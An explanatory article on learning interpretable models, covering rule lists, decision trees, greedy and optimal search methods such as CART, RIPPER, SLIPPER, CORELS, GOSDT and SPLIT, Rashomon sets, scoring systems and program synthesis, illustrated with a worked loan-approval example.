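# Learning human-readable programs as interpretable models

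## What is a learned program, and when is it readable?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. To write a spam filter by hand, a programmer chooses the tests that the filter applies to each message. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies messages that people have already sorted, and a learning algorithm builds the filter from them. The result, which researchers call a model, takes an input, carries out a series of calculations and returns an output. In this sense, every trained model is a program, whether it consists of five rules or is a neural network with billions of stored numbers.

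A readable program is a learned procedure written in symbols that a person can follow step by step, such as rules, a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction), a formula or source code. A model is a black box if a person cannot tell from its stored form, usually millions of numbers or more, how it reaches its outputs. Researchers try to learn readable programs directly from data or to recover them from black-box models.

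The usual setting is supervised learning, in which each example pairs an input with the correct output. The recorded facts about an input are its features. Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. Test error matters more, because a model can reach zero training error by storing every example with its answer, which doesn't help with new cases.

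### Eight loan applications

Suppose a bank records three yes-or-no features of each loan application: whether the loan is large, whether it has a guarantor, and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Experienced staff have decided eight applications, one for each possible combination of answers. The last two columns of the table refer to a neural network introduced below.

| Applicant | Large loan | Guarantor | Missed payment | Staff decision | Unit A | Unit B |
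|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | approve | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | no | no | no | approve | 0 | 1 |

The bank trains on applicants 1 to 6 and holds back 7 and 8 as a test. Suppose the learning algorithm returns this rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides:

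1. If the loan is large and has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the loan is large or the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The order matters because line 2 on its own would turn away applicants 1 and 2. The list matches the staff's decisions on all six training cases and both test cases. A different rule, "approve anyone with a guarantor, unless the loan is small and the applicant missed a payment", also has zero training error, but it wrongly refuses applicant 8, one of the two test cases, so its test error is one half.

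A neural network can compute the same function as the rule list. Such a network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results together with one more stored number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces any negative sum with zero. Write L, G and M for the three features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two units and a final threshold are enough:

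- Unit A = max(0, L + G − 1)
- Unit B = max(0, 1 − L − M)
- If A + B is at least 1, approve; otherwise refuse.

Applicant 3 wants a large loan, has no guarantor and missed a payment, so L = 1, G = 0 and M = 1. In the rule list, line 1 does not apply because there is no guarantor. Line 2 applies because the loan is large, so the answer is to refuse. In the network, unit A is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and unit B is max(0, 1 − 1 − 1) = 0. Their sum is 0, which is below 1, so the answer is again to refuse. The unit columns in the table show that the two programs give the same answer on all eight possible inputs.

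Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be translated quickly into an equivalent network. A unit with n weights of 1 and a bias of −(n − 1) computes AND, a unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes NOT, and OR can be built from those two. Unit A is their AND unit for two inputs. Unit B is an AND of "not large" and "not missed", with the two NOTs built into the weights.

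The weights above are simple because they come from rules. If the bank multiplies both weights and the bias in unit A by 4, then divides that unit's output by 4 before the final sum, every decision stays the same. This works for either unit and any positive number, so infinitely many tables of weights compute the same function, and most of them look nothing like a lending rule.

### What people want from a readable program

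A lender who cares only about the eight answers can use either program. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) attributes the demand for more than correct answers to a mismatch between what test error measures and what matters once a model is in use. In the published version's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, so an image classifier might label everything orange as a basketball and still score well on held-back images from that dataset.

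People hope that reading the program will catch such things. An auditor checking the loan rules can see that they ignore the applicant's address, and can ask whether one missed payment should rule out every small loan. Reading also allows correction. Lipton recounts a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because the asthma patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Someone who can read the model can find that pattern and remove it. Reading can also prove how a program will behave. Since line 1 of the loan rules comes first, the bank knows without testing anyone that it will never refuse a large loan with a guarantor. Scientists want to learn something new about the world, but Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness,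 and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, caution that a model's predictions can match the outcomes, and an explanation can match the model, while the model still works differently from the phenomenon. A readable program removes any doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but it can still misrepresent the phenomenon.

Comparisons of readability can rest on mathematical results as well as intuition. Barceló and colleagues compared classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. One question is whether changing at most k features would reverse a decision. For applicant 3, adding a guarantor is enough. Another is whether some of the features settle the decision regardless of the others, as "large" and "no guarantor" do for the same applicant. A third is how many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to approval.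 For an applicant with no missed payment, three of the four ways do.

| Question | Decision trees | Single linear unit | Networks with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would k changes reverse the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features settle the answer? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

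"Fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The other labels name classes of problems for which, on standard assumptions, no fast general method exists. Networks are at least as hard to analyse as the alternatives in every row. Some questions are hard even for trees. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a tree's answer is NP-complete, and the same problem is easier for a single linear unit. These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, so they don't imply that the bank's two-unit network is hard to analyse. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people can understand.

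### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Many organisations keep a black-box model and add an explanation after training, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against this for decisions with serious consequences, because "Explanations must be wrong." If the simple model matched the black box everywhere, the owner could discard the black box and use the simple model. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

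Suppose a consultant who cannot read the loan network's weights summarizes it as "the network approves applicants who have a guarantor". This summary agrees with the network on six of the eight applicants and fails on 5 and 8. A more awkward problem is that it correctly predicts the refusal of applicant 7 but gives the wrong reason. If applicant 7 is told that the bank refused for lack of a guarantor and then finds one, the applicant becomes identical to applicant 5, and the bank refuses again because of the missed payment.

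Rudin's real example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model fitted to the scores can use race even if COMPAS calculates them without it. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations, but outsiders cannot check because the formula is secret. Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a learned rule list that anyone can inspect. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward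 County, Florida.

Some explanations show how inputs affect a model's output instead of imitating the model. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same image, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Another popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that one standard version of SHAP is, in a precise mathematical sense, fully uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, which most need explaining, but becomes informative once the depth is limited.

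Explanations added to an opaque model can still be useful. Lipton points out that they let people question the model without sacrificing predictive performance, and that human explanations are similar, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. Researchers want explanations of a model to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation can fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results.

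*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one such test: an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. The consultant's summary fails this test, because anyone who believed what it said about applicant 7 would expect approval for applicant 5. Language models' explanations of their own answers did help observers predict the models' behaviour, which is evidence in the explanations' favour. Readable models have a stronger property, because the explanation is the calculation itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls their explanations exact and added explanations approximations.

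### Three kinds of transparency

Whether a model is readable depends on what the reader needs to do with it. Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent.

*Simulatability* is the strictest test. Given the input and the model, a person should be able to work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time, as with applicant 3 above. The bank's rule list passes easily, and so does its network, though the network takes some arithmetic.

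*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning of its own, as the test "blood pressure over 150" does. The features must also make sense, so a short rule over obscure, heavily processed quantities does not qualify. Lipton adds that apparent meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

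*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and mathematicians can prove that training it will reach a unique solution. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A linear model with ten thousand features is transparent in this sense, even though nobody could simulate it by hand.

Billa and colleagues still use these distinctions in their comparison of sixteen interpretable methods. They place decision trees and formula-finding methods under simulatability, linear models under decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar stored examples, under algorithmic transparency.

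### Tracing one decision and reading the whole model

Simulatability covers both following one case through a model and reading the whole model, and the first can take far less work. A decision tree of depth d whose tests each have two outcomes needs at most d tests for one decision but can contain 2^d − 1 tests in all. That is 4 against 15 at depth 4, 10 against 1,023 at depth 10, and 20 against more than a million at depth 20. An applicant could trace one decision through a full depth-20 tree in a few minutes, but an auditor who wanted to know how it treats applicants in general would have to read more than a million tests. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) cites evidence that how well people understand a tree depends heavily on the depth of its paths and on its number of leaves, the end points that hold the predictions.

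Rudin describes a lending model in which this gap is useful. It refuses a loan if any one of many conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades", or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model could contain hundreds of conditions and fill several pages, yet a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies. Rule lists are less convenient because a later rule counts only if the earlier ones failed, so explaining a refusal by line 2 of the bank's list also requires explaining why line 1 did not apply. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) therefore measures an explanation's length by counting the conditions in every rule down to and including the one that applies.

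Even a complete trace can include tests that were not needed to reach the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, consider a function of four features that gives "yes" when the first two are both true or the last two are both true. For an input where only the second feature is false, the tree tests all four, although the last two alone settle the answer. With more pairs of features, the path can grow to any length even though two features still settle the answer. On a significant number of public datasets, most paths in the trees that standard tools produced contained such unnecessary tests. Izza and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that reduces a path to a set of conditions that are all needed to guarantee the answer. Finding the shortest such set is the harder problem that Barceló and colleagues showed to be NP-complete.

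For these reasons, Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. Long rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The bank's network stores eleven numbers, including the zeros and the final threshold, and a careful reader can work out what they all do in a few minutes. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, and few people could hold its overall behaviour in mind, even though each test is in plain words. In one user study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people traced trees more accurately than networks, but the result covers only single decisions by the models they were given.

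Counting tests is an imperfect way to measure readability, because a model can use fewer tests by making each one more complex. An ordinary decision tree compares a feature to a threshold, as in "income below 30,000". Upadhya and Cohen's trees instead use a curve drawn over one feature, which can send several separate ranges of values down the same branch. On a toy dataset where an ordinary tree needs six tests and a depth of four, theirs needs two tests and a depth of two, but the reader has to study a graph at each test.

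## How are short rule lists and decision trees learned from data?

To learn a short rule list or decision tree, an algorithm has to choose among an enormous number of combinations of tests. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite an estimate of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 for data with only 20 yes-or-no features. The most popular methods are greedy, meaning that they add whichever test looks best at each step and never revise the choice. Newer methods search the whole space when the problem is small enough, and can prove that no other model of the same kind scores better.

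### Choosing one test at a time

CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, is the standard greedy method for learning decision trees. It starts with all the training examples in one group and tries every available test that divides the group in two. For each test, it measures how mixed the classes are in the two new groups. With two classes, the usual measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that belongs to one of them. The impurity is 0 if all the examples are in the same class and 0.5 if they are evenly split. CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size, and keeps the test with the lowest average. It then repeats this in each group until a stopping condition applies, such as a minimum group size, and can prune weak branches afterwards. C4.5, a well-known alternative from 1993,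 uses entropy to measure the mixture instead.

The eight loan applications show how this can go wrong. Suppose the bank now trains on all eight, of which staff approved four.

| First test | Approved if yes | Approved if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan? | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor? | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.375 |
| Missed payment? | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.375 |

Splitting on loan size leaves both groups evenly mixed, so CART starts with one of the other two tests, say the guarantor. The tree then needs six leaves and a depth of three to classify all eight applicants correctly. If the bank allows only two tests per applicant, the tree gets two of the eight wrong. A tree that starts with loan size, then checks the guarantor for large loans and missed payments for small ones, gets all eight right with four leaves and a depth of two. CART doesn't find this tree because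 it scores each test on its own, and loan size helps only in combination with another test.

On real data the damage is usually smaller. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, and up to 10 points less on some datasets. Greedy trees can also be longer than necessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a tree with 16 leaves that CART learned from Monk 2, a classic test dataset, beside an optimal tree with 9. A greedy method gives its user no indication of how far its tree is from the best one, as Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*.

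### Growing and pruning rules

Greedy methods can also build a rule set, an unordered collection of if-then rules. RIPPER, which Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced, learns rules for one class, the positive examples, and treats everything else as negative by default. Its main loop has four steps:

1. Divide the remaining examples at random, with two thirds for growing a rule and one third for pruning it.
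2. Start with an empty rule and keep adding the condition that helps most, until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set.
3. Delete conditions from the end of the rule if this improves its score on the pruning set.
4. Add the rule to the set, remove every example it covers, and start again.

The scoring formula strongly affects which rules are learned. Cohen's RIPPER revises an earlier algorithm, IREP, whose pruning score in effect subtracted the negatives a rule covers from the positives. Under that score, a rule covering 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives ranks above one covering 1,000 positives and a single negative, by 1,000 to 999. RIPPER divides the difference by the total number of examples the rule covers, so the first rule scores about 0.33 and the second about 0.998.

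Cohen also changed when the loop stops. IREP stopped as soon as a new rule was wrong more than half the time on the pruning set, which often happened by chance when rules covered few examples. RIPPER instead tracks description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to specify the training answers once the rules are known. It stops when this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest value so far, then deletes rules that take more bits to write down than they save in specifying the answers.

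RIPPER matched or beat C4.5rules, a leading rule learner of the time, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples. C4.5rules slowed down so sharply on larger datasets that Cohen estimated it would need 79 years of computing time for an artificial dataset of 500,000 examples, which IREP processed in about seven minutes.

### Weighted rules

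RIPPER throws away each example once a rule covers it, even if the rule gets it wrong. *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (Cohen and Singer, 1999) presents SLIPPER, which keeps all the examples and changes how much each one counts. This is a form of boosting, a general technique for combining many simple models. Each new model is trained with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones handled badly.

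Every training example has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round SLIPPER grows and prunes one rule, much as RIPPER does. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers, q the total weight of the negative examples it covers, and n the number of training examples. The rule's own weight is

α = ½ ln((p + e) / (q + e)), where e = 1/(2n).

The small number e keeps α finite when a rule covers no negative examples. SLIPPER then multiplies each covered positive example's weight by exp(−α) and each covered negative example's weight by exp(α), and leaves the other weights unchanged. Finally, it rescales all the weights to sum to 1 again.

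If 100 examples each have weight 0.01 and a rule covers 20 positives and 5 negatives, then p = 0.20, q = 0.05 and e = 0.005, so α = ½ ln(0.205 / 0.055), or about 0.66.

| Examples | Number | Weight of each before | Weight of each after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, covered | 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| Negative, covered | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0203 |
| Not covered | 75 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 |

Each of the rule's five mistakes now counts 3.7 times as much as each of its successes, so avoiding them matters more in choosing the next rule. SLIPPER searches for a rule with a high √p − √q, which rewards both accuracy and coverage. The rule above scores 0.224 under the original weights. A rule that covers four positives and no negatives is more accurate but scores only 0.2.

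To classify a new case, SLIPPER adds the weights of all the rules that cover it and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Only a default rule, which covers every case, has a negative weight. If the default weight is −0.40, a case that also meets only the rule above gets a total of 0.26 and a positive prediction. A case that meets only the default rule gets −0.40 and a negative prediction. A reader explaining a prediction can ignore the rules that don't cover that case, unlike in earlier applications of boosting to rules, where every rule could affect every prediction.

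SLIPPER had a lower error rate than RIPPER on 20 of 32 benchmark problems. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) compared 12 interpretable methods on eight tabular datasets, in 4,510 runs, and found that SLIPPER was the strongest baseline. They then built CLIPPER, which replaces SLIPPER's search with a language model that writes each rule.

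### Finding the best rule list

Boosting gives no guarantee that a better or shorter set of rules doesn't exist. To get one, researchers first have to define "best" as a single number. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give each rule list the score

R = (share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

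where lower is better and the final "otherwise" line does not count as a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples.

CORELS uses branch and bound to find the rule list with the lowest score. It starts from the empty list and adds one rule at a time. The first rule that applies to an example determines its classification, so later rules cannot correct a mistake made by earlier ones. The errors of the opening rules plus their length penalty are therefore a lower bound on the score of every list that begins with them.

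Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and 12% error, for a score of 0.15. CORELS then evaluates two opening rules that already misclassify 14% of the data. Their bound is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, so no list that begins with them can beat 0.15, and CORELS discards all such lists. With 122 candidate conditions, that removes nearly 1.7 million five-rule lists in one step. If the opening rules misclassified 12.5% instead, the bound would be 0.145, but any further rule would raise it to at least 0.155, so CORELS could still discard all the longer lists.

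CORELS shrinks the search in several other ways. Each rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a share λ of the examples, or it could not reduce the error enough to offset its own penalty. Different orderings of the same opening conditions leave the same examples for later rules, so the algorithm keeps only the best ordering. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, every model must get one of them wrong, so CORELS can add that error to the bound in advance. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one found is provably optimal.

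CORELS spends most of its running time proving that the list it found is optimal. On records of police stops in New York, with λ = 0.01, it found the best list in about 0.008 seconds and took another 70 seconds to finish the proof. With λ = 0.0025, which permits longer lists, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

The rule list that Rudin compared with the COMPAS score came from CORELS and uses only age, sex and prior offences. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 records from Broward County, set λ to 0.005, and trained ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. In seven of the ten runs, CORELS returned the same list except that the rule for people with two or three prior offences covered ages 21 and 22 instead of 21 to 23. The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On average, the lists predicted about 66.5%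 of the test cases correctly, against 66.0% for COMPAS. That difference is well within the variation between the ten test sets, and none of the eight other learning methods in the comparison did significantly better or worse. All of these accuracies are modest, since 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge and always predicting "no" would be right about 54% of the time.

None of the optimal lists used race, even when Angelino and colleagues made it available. Both the lists and COMPAS still gave false alarms more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The lists use age and criminal history, and Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and to have longer criminal histories. The proof of optimality does not show whether this is fair. It also applies only to the training score, for one value of λ and one set of candidate conditions, so a different list could do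 better on new cases.

### Finding the best tree

The same approach works for trees, but there are far more trees than rule lists of a given depth. GOSDT, an algorithm by Lin and colleagues, minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of leaves. It divides the problem into subproblems, each of which is to find the best subtree for one group of examples. Different sequences of tests often lead to the same group. In the loan data, "large, then guarantor" and "guarantor, then large" both lead to applicants 1 and 2. GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the examples in it, so it has to solve the subproblem for these two applicants only once.

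For each subproblem, GOSDT keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best score. It can drop a test as soon as the lower bound for starting with that test is no better than a score it can already reach another way. In the loan data, the four-leaf tree that starts with loan size makes no errors, so with λ = 0.05 it scores 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If a tree starts with the guarantor instead, each side contains both approvals and refusals. A side that becomes a single leaf gets at least one of the eight applicants wrong, so it adds at least 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 to the score. A side that is divided again has at least two leaves, so it adds at least 0.10. The two sides together add at least 0.20, so no tree that starts with the guarantor can score below 0.20. The same argument rules out starting with missed payments, which proves that the four-leaf tree is optimal.

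If the user stops GOSDT early, it reports the remaining gap between its bounds. The best possible tree can be better than the one found so far by at most this gap, a guarantee that CART does not provide.

Exact search remains slow because the problem is NP-hard, and each extra feature or level of depth multiplies the number of possible trees. Numerical data make this much worse. GOSDT works with yes-or-no features, so it turns a column with 500 different incomes into 499 features, one for each possible threshold. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring a threshold if the examples on either side of it had the same answer. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit at thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features for a search of about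 ten minutes.

### Searching only the top of the tree

SPLIT, a 2025 algorithm by Babbar and colleagues, saves time by searching thoroughly only near the root of the tree, where choices matter most because they affect every later test. In large collections of near-optimal trees, they found that the tests near the leaves were usually the ones a greedy method would have chosen.

The user of SPLIT sets a maximum depth, such as 5, and a lookahead depth, such as 2. SPLIT considers every combination of tests for the top two levels and scores each one by completing the tree greedily. It then keeps the best top and replaces each greedy lower part with the best subtree, found by exact search. With 100 features, a full search to depth 5 involves around 200⁵, or 320 billion, subproblems in the worst case. With a lookahead of 2, SPLIT's work grows only with the cube of the number of features.

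SPLIT took about 10 seconds on data about bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, while GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and had a similar score on test data. Babbar and colleagues report that, across their experiments, SPLIT was often more than 100 times as fast as other methods for optimal trees, with a negligible loss of accuracy. It was sometimes slower when the penalty allowed only a few leaves, but in those cases all the methods finished in about a second.

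A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks one level ahead to choose a test, then repeats the process in each branch. It took about a second on most problems. One level is enough for the loan example, because completing the tree greedily after "large loan" produces the perfect four-leaf tree, while doing so after either of the other two tests produces a tree that scores worse.

Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT's tree never has a worse training score than the tree from a greedy, entropy-based method under the same limits, although it is not guaranteed to be the best possible tree. They also prove that, for any depth limit, some data exist on which SPLIT is almost perfect and the greedy method is barely better than random guessing.

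### Scoring systems

Doctors often use another kind of readable program, a scoring system, which gives whole-number points for each risk factor and adds them up. SLIPPER also adds up weights, but they are decimals such as 0.66 and −0.40, which are awkward to add by hand at a bedside. A common solution is to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights. Angelino and colleagues describe a rule for police searches whose designers began with 7,705 variables, kept three, and rounded their weights to 3, 1 and 1. Rounding can make a model less accurate, and the rounded points are not guaranteed to be the best available.

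RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches directly for small whole-number points that predict risk well, with a penalty for each factor it uses. Researchers used it to create 2HELPS2B, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of a seizure, mainly from recordings of brain activity. One pattern, brief rhythmic discharges, is worth two points. Five other findings, including a previous seizure, are worth one point each. A patient with both brief rhythmic discharges and a previous seizure has three points, for an estimated risk of about 50%. A patient with zero points has an estimated risk below 5%.

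### Finding all the good trees

Thousands of other trees may score almost as well as the optimal one, and one of them might suit its users better because it is smaller, treats two groups more equally, or avoids a feature that is expensive to measure. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose score is within a chosen margin of the best one.

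Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it as follows. Let C(T) be the score of tree T, meaning its training error plus λ times its number of leaves, and let T* be the best tree with depth at most d. For a margin ε, the Rashomon set is

{ T : depth(T) ≤ d and C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × C(T*) }.

If the best score is 0.20 and ε is 0.03, the set contains every tree that scores at most 0.20 × (1 + 0.03) = 0.206. Babbar and colleagues instead use C(T) ≤ C(T*) + ε, which raises the limit to 0.23, so the limit depends on which definition a paper uses. With the loan data and λ = 0.05, the six-leaf tree that starts with the guarantor scores 0.30. Under the first definition, it enters the set only when ε reaches 0.5.

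With ten features and a depth limit of four, a Rashomon set may contain more than 10¹² trees. An earlier algorithm, TreeFARMS, lists every tree within the margin but in no particular order, so users may run out of memory if they pick too large a margin and may miss the best trees if they stop early.

SORTeD produces the trees in order, starting with the best. For a given first test, a tree's score is the sum of the scores of its left and right subtrees, so SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the two best subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 on the left, and 0.10 and 0.32 on the right. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best replaces one of its subtrees with the second on that side's list, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, so SORTeD returns the tree with 0.42 and saves the other for later. It computes more subtrees only when it needs them. SORTeD was up to 100 times as fast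 as TreeFARMS at finding complete sets.

Ordering the trees from best to worst is useful because a small part of the set may be enough. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much the trees' scores worsened without them. On 26 of 29 datasets, the five most important features were the same or nearly the same whether they used the best 100 trees or the best 10,000. When they used the single best tree instead of the best 100, this held on 19 datasets.

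PRAXIS, a 2026 algorithm by Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of finding every tree in order to run much faster. For each possible test, it uses a modified LicketySPLIT to build a good subtree quickly on each side. If the two subtrees' scores add up to more than the Rashomon limit, PRAXIS discards the test and everything below it. Otherwise it explores both sides, and whenever it finds a better subtree on one side, it allows a correspondingly worse score on the other. Every tree it returns can be checked against the limit, but if a quick subtree is worse than the best one, PRAXIS can discard a test used by trees that belong in the set.

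On each of 22 datasets for which Heile and colleagues had the complete set of trees, PRAXIS found more than 98% of them on average, and often all of them. On Churn, which has 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took more than 34 hours. On Higgs, a physics dataset with 11 million examples, PRAXIS finished in 40 minutes. No other method finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory, so Heile and colleagues had no complete set to check the result against.

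## How does a computer search for programs with loops, relations and reusable functions?

Rule lists and decision trees test the recorded features of one case at a time. They cannot repeat a step until a list runs out, or express that one person is another's grandparent. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or another specification, can produce programs that do both. These programs are harder to find because there are far more of them to search through.

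### Programming by example

In programming by example, a user supplies some inputs with their correct outputs, and a computer searches for a program that maps each input to its output. A few examples rarely determine which program the user wants. *Introduction to Inductive Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example factorial(6) = 720, which an enormous number of other functions also satisfy, including one that returns 720 for every input.

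Researchers reduce the ambiguity with a domain-specific language, a small programming language that fixes which programs the search may consider. Solar-Lezama's example language works on lists. It can sort a list, cut out part of it, join two lists, measure a list's length, find the first zero, and run the whole program again on another list. In this language, the following program reverses a list:

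`recursive(in[0 + 1, len(in)]) + in[0, 0]`

The word `in` stands for the input list, and positions count from 0. The program sets the first item aside, runs itself on the rest, and puts the first item at the end. Given [1, 2, 3], it reverses [2, 3] to get [3, 2], then puts 1 at the end to get [3, 2, 1]. It stops calling itself when the list is empty. Infinitely many programs in a general-purpose language turn the numbers 1 to 8 into 8 to 1, but the shortest program that does so in this small language is the correct one.

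The simplest search tries every program in order of size, which soon becomes impossible. Suppose a language has 10 basic terms and five operators that each combine two expressions. If a single term has depth one, the language has 10 + 5 × 10² = 510 expressions of depth two or less. Each further level of depth roughly squares the count and multiplies it by five, because an operator can combine any two expressions from the levels below.

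| Maximum depth | Number of expressions | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 510 | less than a millisecond |
| 3 | 1,300,510 | 1.3 seconds |
| 4 | about 8.5 trillion | 98 days |
| 5 | about 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 11 trillion years |

### Pruning and guiding the search

Many of these expressions are duplicates. For example, there are five ways to put brackets in a sum of four terms, all with the same value. Solar-Lezama shows how to write a language that allows only one of them. Types remove other candidates. `sort` takes a list, so the search never needs to build `sort(len(in))`, which would sort a number.

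The order of construction matters too. A top-down search chooses the outermost operation first and then fills in the gaps, so it can abandon a partial program once no way of filling the gaps would fit the examples. A bottom-up search builds small expressions first and combines them. If several expressions give the same results on all the examples, it can keep just one. Sometimes a computer can avoid trial and error, much as a person can solve 4n = 28 by dividing 28 by 4.

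These methods discard bad candidates but give little indication of which remaining ones are promising, so researchers use neural networks to predict this. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri describes an early example called RobustFill. Its network takes input-output pairs and estimates which programs are likely to fit them, and the search tries the most likely programs first. A poor estimate can slow the search, but the computer can still run each candidate on the examples and reject those that don't fit.

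The resulting programs can be short even when the data are complicated. NEAR, another method that combines neural networks with program search, used measurements of laboratory mice's movements to learn a program that recognises when they sniff each other. The program reports a sniff if the mice are close together or have similar accelerations. It was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a neural network.

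### Learning relations from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules about how things are related. The user supplies background facts, positive examples of the relation to be learned, and negative examples. Suppose the facts are that Ada is Ben's parent, Ben is Cleo's parent and Cleo is Dan's parent. The positive examples are that Ada is Cleo's grandparent and Ben is Dan's. The negative examples are that Ada is not Ben's grandparent and Cleo is not Ada's. An ILP system could then learn this rule, or clause:

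`grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. The letters can stand for anyone, so the rule also works for families that were not in the data.

"Ancestor" needs a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, because the chain of parents can have any length:

`ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).`
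`ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).`

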